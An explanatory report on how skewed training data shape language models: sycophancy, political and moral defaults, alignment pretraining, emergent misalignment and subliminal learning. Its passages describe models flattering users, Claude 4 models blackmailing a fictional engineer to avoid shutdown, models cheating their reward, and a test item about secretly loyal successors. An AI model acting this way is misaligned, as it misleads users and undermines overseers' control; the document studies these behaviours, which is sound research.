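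OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This could happen even if the main signal itself stayed the same. As a made-up example, suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreement, while user ratings score agreement 0.5 higher than corrections. If user ratings have a weight of 20%, corrections are ahead by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. At equal weights, agreement is ahead by 0.10. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published training runs that separate the effects of the changes.

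Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference data are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. Thumbs ratings and Chatbot Arena votes both come from the people who wrote the prompts. Chatbot Arena had the largest gap for invalid moral and personal claims, but the three datasets differ in too many ways to test the conjecture.

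OpenAI missed the problem before release because none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive numbers. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

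By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight.

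### Sycophancy before preference training

If preference training were the main cause, models should be much less sycophantic before it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three small open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it sides with the user's stated opinion (50% would be neutral), and whether it validates the user and avoids direct criticism when giving personal advice.

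| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tulu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
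| | Tulu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tulu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four were for Olmo 3. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed sycophancy at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Even the base models sided with the user's opinion about 72% of the time. Text that opens with a person's views may often continue with similar views, and if so, a base model that mirrors the user is reproducing a pattern in its training data. The first test is harder to interpret for base models, which may give up a correct answer because they are erratic rather than deferential.

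Yang and colleagues also searched the training data using a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning data. The high-scoring data contained many words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure warmth. Preferred answers also scored higher than rejected ones in all three model families, as the usual explanation predicts.

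Preference training may still have contributed indirectly. Other companies' models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had gone through preference training themselves. If that training made them agreeable, a small model could learn the habit by imitating them, as OpenAI's later models learned to mention goblins from recycled answers. The researchers cannot trace this influence because the larger models' training data are not public. Their evidence does show that changing only the preference stage would leave most of the sycophancy in these three models.

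### How the models of 2026 score

Simple tests no longer tell recent models apart. In a small sample reported in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), 22 of 24 results on basic sycophancy questions were 0%. Longer conversations are harder for the models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight models in 390 scenarios, with five messages from each side. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them.

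The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, and when they had two versions of a scenario, they kept the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, so these percentages don't estimate the rate of sycophancy in everyday use. In Anthropic's study of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, quoted by Willison (2026), 9% contained sycophancy. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

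A system prompt that put accuracy first lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. But it also made the models colder. On 110 separate scenarios that tested whether a model acknowledged what the user was going through, Gemini's failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both warmth and accuracy lowered Gemini's sycophancy failures to 24.9% without making it colder, though Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules. Anthropic reports a milder version of this trade-off in training, with Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging or dismissive.

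Models across the industry show little sign of steady improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models the same 60 opening messages, in which users said which way they were leaning on a decision. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. One-sided arguments need not be false, so this measure is broader than the others. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored almost the same, 1.43 and 1.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that the generation between them did worse.

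### The comparison with DeepDream's dogs

DeepDream's dogs and sycophancy are both defaults that come from skewed training data, and repeated reinforcement can turn either from a weak tendency into a strong one. But the dogs look similar whoever supplies the picture, while the content of a sycophantic answer depends on the user's views. If half of a model's users believe a claim, half reject it, and the model agrees with all of them, its answers will be evenly divided, so counting the opinions in its output wouldn't reveal the sycophancy. A tester has to ask the same question on behalf of users with different views and see whether the answer changes.

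In this respect sycophancy is closer to semantic leakage, where mentioning koalas changes what a model gives as a man's favourite food. The user's view acts as a cue, and information about the user can strengthen its effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

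The skews also differ in origin. ImageNet's organisers added the dog breeds without anyone having asked for pictures full of dogs, whereas raters comparing two answers sometimes chose the agreeable one because they liked it better. In those cases, collecting more ratings from the same people would only measure their preference more precisely. The reward model would be accurate, and the mistake would be treating what people like in the moment as a measure of a good answer.

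However, people do not want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants make decisions, some after talking to a chatbot with an ordinary prompt and some after talking to one told to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The near-zero gap in Community Alignment also suggests that the preference for agreement depends on whom developers ask and how they ask. Collecting ratings differently could therefore remove some of that preference before training begins.

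## Skewed political and moral content, and what models come to endorse

A sycophantic model adopts the user's opinions, but models also take positions when the user has expressed none. One possible source is the political content of the training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured that content in six datasets from three families of open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. (The figures here come from the September 2026 version of the paper.) The researchers chose these families because their training data do not overlap. They sampled English documents, left out code and mathematics, and had language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

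| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
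| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contain less political text than its pretraining data, Dolma 3, but have a much larger skew. In the fine-tuning data, 86% of the political documents lean left, compared with 64% in Dolma 3. Other companies' models generated much of the fine-tuning text, so part of this skew may come from those models.

In a test on US news articles, the classifiers found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If they miss documents at the same rates in Dolma 3, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is about 2.25 instead of 1.77. False positives could instead inflate the ratio. About 94% of Dolma 3 is neutral, so wrongly labelling just 1% of the neutral documents as left-leaning would account for a quarter of the left-leaning total. Sorting news articles by the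 known leaning of their outlet, which doesn't depend on the classifiers, also showed a skew to the left in three of the pretraining datasets.

### Stances in the data and in the models

Ceron and colleagues also compared data and models on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state and restricting migration. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. A dataset's stance on a policy is then

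S = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

which runs from −1 to 1. If 75 documents support a policy and 25 oppose it, the stance is 0.5.

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negated and a reversed one, combined these with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on a policy is

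(1/n) Σ aⱼrⱼ

where n is the number of relevant statements, aⱼ is 1 if agreeing with statement j supports the policy and −1 if it opposes it, and rⱼ is the model's response on a scale from −1 to 1. The negated and reversed wordings partly cancel out any tendency to agree with every statement.

Across seven pairings of a model with its data, the average correlation between the two stances was 0.88. The correlation was highest for Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, at 0.96, but was already above 0.9 for the base model. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

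These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each uses only eight issues, and the 95% interval for Falcon runs from 0.46 to 0.98. A correlation also compares the pattern of stances but ignores their overall strength. A model that took every position twice as strongly as its data would still have a correlation of 1, so the result can't show whether models amplify the skew.

A larger problem is that the pretraining datasets contain nearly the same stances, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon's stances would probably match Olmo's data about as well as its own. The result fits the idea that models learn political stances from their data, but it doesn't show that differences in data produce differences in stance. The labelling adds further doubt, because GPT-5.4 mini labelled the documents. If it reads ambiguous documents in line with its own stances, and other models share those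 stances, the labelling would raise the correlation between the models and their data. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association and leave experiments that change the training data to future work.

### Moral and cultural defaults

Most pretraining text is in English, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which this skews models toward the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Consistent with this, *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes a study that put moral dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages and found that, for most countries, the models' choices agreed only weakly with the country's measured preferences. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found only sparse links between models' judgements in a language and the moral values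 of its native speakers, so changing the language does not reliably make a model reflect its speakers' values.

These studies show a mismatch but not its cause. Weak agreement with a country's preferences could come from the pretraining text, post-training or inconsistent answers. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of people and found that the differences grew as models became more capable. If models were just learning to imitate the public, we would expect the differences to shrink.

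Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced one moral leaning in reward models to pretraining. They scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored forms of "love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten reward models and 27 such positive questions, those built on Llama tended to rank words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma tended to rank words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on 27 negative questions, such as what the worst thing ever is, which is consistent with the same leaning. The base models' own probabilities already showed the difference.

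The researchers then trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even with that much data, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two.

An inherited leaning can therefore enter preference training twice, through the reference model's probabilities and through the reward. If the reference model is twice as likely to praise freedom as love, and a reward model built on the same base scores freedom 0.1 higher, training with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1 raises the odds of freedom over love to 5.4 to 1. A stronger penalty would bring the odds back toward 2 to 1, but not to an even split.

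The experiment traces the leaning to pretraining, but not to any particular skew in the data. Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as in data, and nobody outside Meta and Google can count the passages praising freedom or love in the models' pretraining text.

### Whether users can still steer the model

A model's default political leaning matters less if users can override it. Someone who asks for a conservative case against a tax should get one even if the model leans the other way. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether one-sided training affects a model's ability to follow such requests as well as its default leaning.

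The researchers used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one at each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they fine-tuned one copy of a model toward each end, using GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

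With further training, the models also began to choose the trained answer even when the prompt told them to take the other side. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, preference training on pairs and reinforcement learning with a reward model, and the effect was stronger when the KL penalty was weaker. When the models answered in their own words instead of picking an option, they also lost the ability to take the other side, but later in training.

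The models mostly failed because they could no longer match answers to sides, not because they identified the requested answer but didn't give it. When Dierking and colleagues trained the most affected Llama models only to match answers to viewpoints, their ability to follow either side rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the trained default largely remained. The matching questions resembled the steering prompts, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a similar task. Still, a model can apparently have a strong default without losing steerability.

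No developer trains an assistant on a single cultural dimension with every example on one side, and the researchers say the experiment is not meant to describe deployed models. But skewed ratings can produce a similar result. By the arithmetic used earlier for sycophancy, if raters favour one side 56% of the time, training at β = 0.1 would make an evenly divided model take that side 92% of the time. There is some evidence of a similar problem in practice, as *Training-Free Cultural Alignment* found that a paragraph describing a country's values barely moved a model from its default.

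Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to control the default directly. The developer specifies a target distribution q over viewpoints, and training penalises the model for straying from it. For a given question, the best distribution is then

p*(s) ∝ p(s)^(1−α) q(s)^α

where p(s) is how often ordinary preference training would lead the model to express viewpoint s, and α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). If ordinary training would express one of two views 99% of the time and the target is an even split, the favoured view appears 91% of the time at α = 0.5 and 61% at α = 0.9. The method changes only how often each view appears, not which answers the model prefers within a view. So far the researchers have tried it in two small preliminary tests, where it moved the model closer to the target.

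### Pretraining on text about AI

Showing that value-laden pretraining text causes a change in behaviour requires varying the text and training the model again. *Alignment Pretraining* reports such an experiment with text about AI. Web text contains much fiction and commentary about misaligned AI, which doesn't act as its developers and users intend and might deceive them or resist shutdown. A model could learn from this text to expect such behaviour from an AI assistant, and then behave that way when a prompt casts it as one.

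The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality material. One model received this data unchanged. For another, they removed text about AI and about hostile non-human minds, using a filter that flagged 9.3% of the web documents. The last two received the unchanged data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, stories and lectures, about AIs facing difficult choices. The AIs made misaligned choices in one model's documents and aligned choices in the other's.

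The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers had generated thousands of training documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

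| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The models differ only in their data, so this is good evidence that text about AI affects which action a model picks. The benefit of the aligned documents carried over to questions without matching documents, but the harm from the misaligned documents did not. Each question has two options, which the researchers presented in both orders, so a model with no preference would score 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% with the misaligned documents may therefore mean that the model lost a slight preference for the aligned action without gaining one for the misaligned action.

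The filtering result is also ambiguous. The filter removed friendly and neutral text about AI as well as hostile text, so the result does not isolate the effect of stories about dangerous machines.

All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on unchanged data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added aligned documents. The model trained with added misaligned documents also did better than the one trained on unchanged data. The researchers suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make a model easier to train out of it. However, adding the misaligned documents in other ways did produce increases in misalignment that lasted through post-training. A skew toward bad examples in pretraining therefore does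 not reliably produce a worse assistant, and the timing seems to matter.

The models were small, the researchers trained each one only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from taking action. AI companies have since tried similar documents with larger models and more realistic tests.

### Results from larger models

OpenAI's March 2026 post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same synthetic documents on a model similar to o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained copies on about 340 million tokens of aligned or misaligned documents, then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect.

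On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on all but two tests, and on one of those two the copy trained on misaligned documents scored higher. Both copies did at least as well as a model that had seen neither set, so OpenAI suggested that the documents mainly make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behave. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

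In an earlier Anthropic test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had covered chat but not this kind of autonomous work, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. They thought science fiction was the most likely source of that expectation. As evidence, they found that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it intends Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

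This supports the idea that a model relies on what it learned in pretraining where later training gives no guidance. It is weaker evidence that science fiction did harm, because good stories could help even if bad ones had done none. Anthropic did not retrain Claude without the science fiction.

The two companies' results may be less contradictory than they seem. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour and were followed by training aimed at the same character, whereas OpenAI's were followed by training on unrelated tasks. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how much the later data matter. They had a model assign crews to trading voyages, either by an egalitarian charter or by lowest cost. They trained it on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same answer. When the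 rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen against the charter, that rate fell to 13%, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Earlier documents can thus determine what a model does where the fine-tuning examples don't, but a few conflicting examples can outweigh them. The charter also had rules that the fine-tuning examples neither illustrated nor contradicted. Training on documents about those rules raised the largest model's compliance with them only from 19% to 53%. The small but heavily skewed fine-tuning and preference datasets therefore matter more for a model's politics than their size suggests.

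### How narrow data can change behaviour broadly

Training on one kind of value-laden data can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known case in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models went on to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the insecure code when the request presented it as teaching material, so the flawed code alone was not responsible.

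Other researchers have produced the effect with harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models also became more broadly misaligned as they learned to cheat by exploiting flaws in their reward during reinforcement learning, while runs in which models never learned to cheat showed no such change. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the wider misalignment mostly did not appear.

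Bayes' rule may explain why the context matters so much. Suppose a model has learned many characters from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning shifts the odds between them. The odds start at 999 to 1 in favour of a careful assistant over a malicious one, and the malicious one is 50 times as likely to hand over insecure code without a warning. One example of such unflagged code raises the probability of the malicious character from 0.1% to about 5%, and a second independent example raises it to 71%. That character would also give bad medical advice. But if the user asks for insecure code for a security course, a careful assistant would write it too, so the example barely changes the odds.

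There is evidence that something like this calculation happens inside the models, though fine-tuning does not literally perform it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that is shared by four unrelated subjects and exists before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had never had the harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. On this account, fine-tuning on narrow data selects a character the model already learned in pretraining rather than teaching it a new one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds that the effect varies across questions, and that a model's activity on a question before fine-tuning helps to predict how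 badly it will answer afterwards.

Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. For instance, misaligned models had seemed to recover after a handful of good examples largely because those examples differed in length from the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that the usual test does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The effect has appeared in enough models and datasets to be real, but percentages from different papers are not comparable.

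Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained OpenAI models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests, including tests outside the areas they had been trained on. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. This reduced the model's own misbehaviour in tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled those tests, and the model trained on advice did better on a broader assessment.

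### The argument from dogs to values

With these studies in hand, it is possible to spell out the argument that a skew in values distorts a language model as the dog breeds distorted DeepDream's pictures:

1. Training data contain more of some political and moral positions than of others.
2. A model trained on such data takes the more common position by default.
3. Post-training preserves or strengthens that default.
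4. The default affects the model's behaviour beyond the subjects on which the data were skewed.
5. The result is a distortion, as a dog in a picture of a cloud is.

The training data contain more of some political positions than others, at least on a left-right scale in English text. Much less is known about other moral dimensions in the training data, because researchers have mostly studied them in the models' output.

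Two lines of evidence suggest that models adopt the more common position in their training data, but neither directly tests this for political views. The political evidence is correlational. The controlled evidence concerns text about AI, which may be a special case because it describes the role the model later plays. Models also read about voters and politicians, but they aren't usually prompted to be one. The missing experiment would pretrain identical models on different mixtures of political text and compare their stances.

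Document counts may also be a poor way to predict a model's defaults. DeepDream's dogs may come more from the breed labels than from the number of dog pictures, and lighthouses are common in generated stories despite being rare in the training data. Similarly, a few thousand fine-tuning answers could affect a model's political default more than millions of web pages.

The evidence is mixed on whether post-training removes the defaults a model learned earlier. Olmo 3's political stances kept the same direction through every stage, and its later data were more skewed than its earlier data. Reward models keep part of their base model's leaning. But post-training reversed the effect of the misaligned documents in *Alignment Pretraining*, and most of the effect faded in OpenAI's larger model. Whether a default survives seems to depend on whether the later data match it, contradict it or do neither.

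There is strong evidence that a default learned from some kinds of data spreads to other subjects, but there is none for political text. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the fine-tuning examples consistently showed an assistant doing harm. A pretraining corpus in which 6% of documents are political, and nearly two-thirds of those lean left, is a much weaker and more mixed signal, and none of these studies shows that it changes how a model writes code or gives medical advice. In the experiment on unsafe images, adding them to the training data increased unsafe output only when the prompt invited it. A political skew might similarly affect answers to political questions and little else.

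### Skews that developers want

The last premise is a value judgement, and many people would reject it as a general rule. The best result in *Alignment Pretraining* came from deliberately skewing the data with documents that showed AIs behaving as the researchers wanted, rather than as AIs behave in existing fiction or in reality. Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs skew the data in the same way. A developer who insisted on an even split between aligned and misaligned examples would be choosing a worse model.

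Politics is harder because people disagree about the goal, but a political skew is not necessarily an error. If most documents about pollution favour environmental protection, that may partly reflect evidence about pollution's effects. Ceron and colleagues leave the relation between political stance and factual accuracy to future research. They do not recommend equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, and they consider complete neutrality impossible because giving every opinion an equal chance would include defences of Nazism. Dierking and colleagues note that a narrow default can be intended and useful, provided that users can override it.

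An even split also requires someone to decide where the middle is. The classifiers in the political study were tested on American news, while the statements for the models came from European elections, and a policy that counts as left-wing in one country can be the consensus in another. An even split doesn't match public opinion either. If 80% of people support a policy, a model that argues against it half the time overrepresents the opponents. Matching public opinion instead would require choosing which public to match, because a model with users in a hundred countries cannot have every country's average opinion as its default.

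These objections show that a skew is not automatically a fault, but they do not justify any particular skew. Olmo 3's developers chose their pretraining mix for its scores on tests of ability, and its political ratio of 1.77 to 1 appears to be a by-product, much as the dogs were a by-product of a contest about distinguishing similar things. Ceron and colleagues ask for documentation of what the data contain, so that people who use or regulate a model can judge the skew for themselves.

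## Why a skew in values can go unnoticed, and how to look for one

Even if the training data were fully documented, someone would still have to notice how a skew changed the model's answers. Dogs and goblins were easy to notice because they look out of place in a picture of a cloud or a reply about software. They were also easy to count because each has a name that a program can search for. OpenAI's goblin investigation began because a researcher had noticed a few goblins and asked for a count.

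A skew in values is harder to catch because there is no telltale word to search for. Suppose a city council uses a model to summarise the arguments about rent control, and the model usually gives three reasons for one side and two for the other. No single summary looks wrong, because one side may well have more good arguments about a particular proposal. A reader would need to compare many summaries and then decide how often each side should get the longer list, which tenants, landlords and economists would not agree on.

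The council could ask people or another model to flag one-sided summaries, but a judge that leans the same way will tend to find them balanced. There is some evidence that model judges are weakest where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent human ratings for each of many answers to open-ended requests. Language models and reward models matched the human ratings less well on answers that divided the raters. Some of this may be unavoidable, since an average of conflicting ratings is a noisier target. Most of the requests were also not political.

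### How many answers a comparison takes

A rare leaning takes many answers to detect, even if a grader recognises every case. Suppose that 0.5% of an old model's answers contain an unprompted endorsement of some policy, and that the rate in the new model is 1%. To detect the rise, a tester needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers from each model. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The result is 7.84 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 answers per model. A rise from 1% to 10% would take only about 100. At a hundred million answers a day, the smaller rise would still add 500,000 endorsements daily.

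A real grader makes mistakes. If it catches 80% of the endorsements and wrongly flags 1% of the other answers, it will record rates of about 1.4% and 1.8%, and the tester will need about 15,700 answers per model.

Testing for many leanings at once takes fewer answers than one might expect. To test for 1,000 leanings and keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the tester can divide the 5% by 1,000, which raises z₁ to 4.06 and n to about 14,300. The same answers can be used for every test, and they are cheap to generate. Hamilton and Mimno paid about $180 for their 20,000 stories, though they used small models to save money. Thinking of the 1,000 leanings and building a reliable grader for each is harder.

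### Comparing models with one another

When there is no agreed correct rate, a tester might compare a model with its competitors and look into anything unusual. This fails if the competitors share the model's leaning, because the comparison then shows no difference.

Jiang and colleagues found that models resemble one another on open-ended requests. They put 100 such requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. For the 25 models they describe in detail, two different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some answers shared exact wording. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers suggest that the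 models share training data or learned from each other's output, but could not check this because most developers keep their data private.

Random pairs are a weak comparison, since two answers to the same request will share a subject and a format whatever they say. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. They treat a similarity above 0.8 as the main sign of convergence, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs already exceeded it. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, which would show how much of that excess is specific to models.

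The critics' own data still illustrate the problem. They asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. A tester who compared these models only with each other would conclude that it is normal to compare time to a river this often.

These experiments measured ideas and wording rather than political or moral positions, so they do not show that models share a leaning. Comparing models can reveal a leaning that only some of them have, such as the preference for "love" or "freedom" in reward models, but not one they all share.

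### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If answers are hard to judge, a tester can't rely on reading the training data instead. The lighthouse stories were too rare in Olmo 3's post-training data for a reader to have predicted the habit. A model can even pick up a trait from data with no mention of it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and named subliminal learning.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with new traits. They told a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loved a particular animal or person, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that was not purely numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. They fine-tuned a control student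 on numbers the model had produced without the system prompt, then asked both students for their favourites.

In a Qwen model, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. Inspecting the teacher's numbers would not have helped much to detect this. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's, it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

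A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the original model's by a small change Δ. On any set of prompts, its outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If a student with the original weights learns to match those outputs by least squares, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

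Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. If the step has any effect, it moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, even when the prompts are about numbers. A student with different weights has a different J, so the guarantee disappears.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested what happens without the guarantee. They used small open models, mainly Pythia, which has versions that differ in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and the typical size of the increase in those cases.

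| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared origin is therefore not strictly necessary, but the effect is usually small without one.

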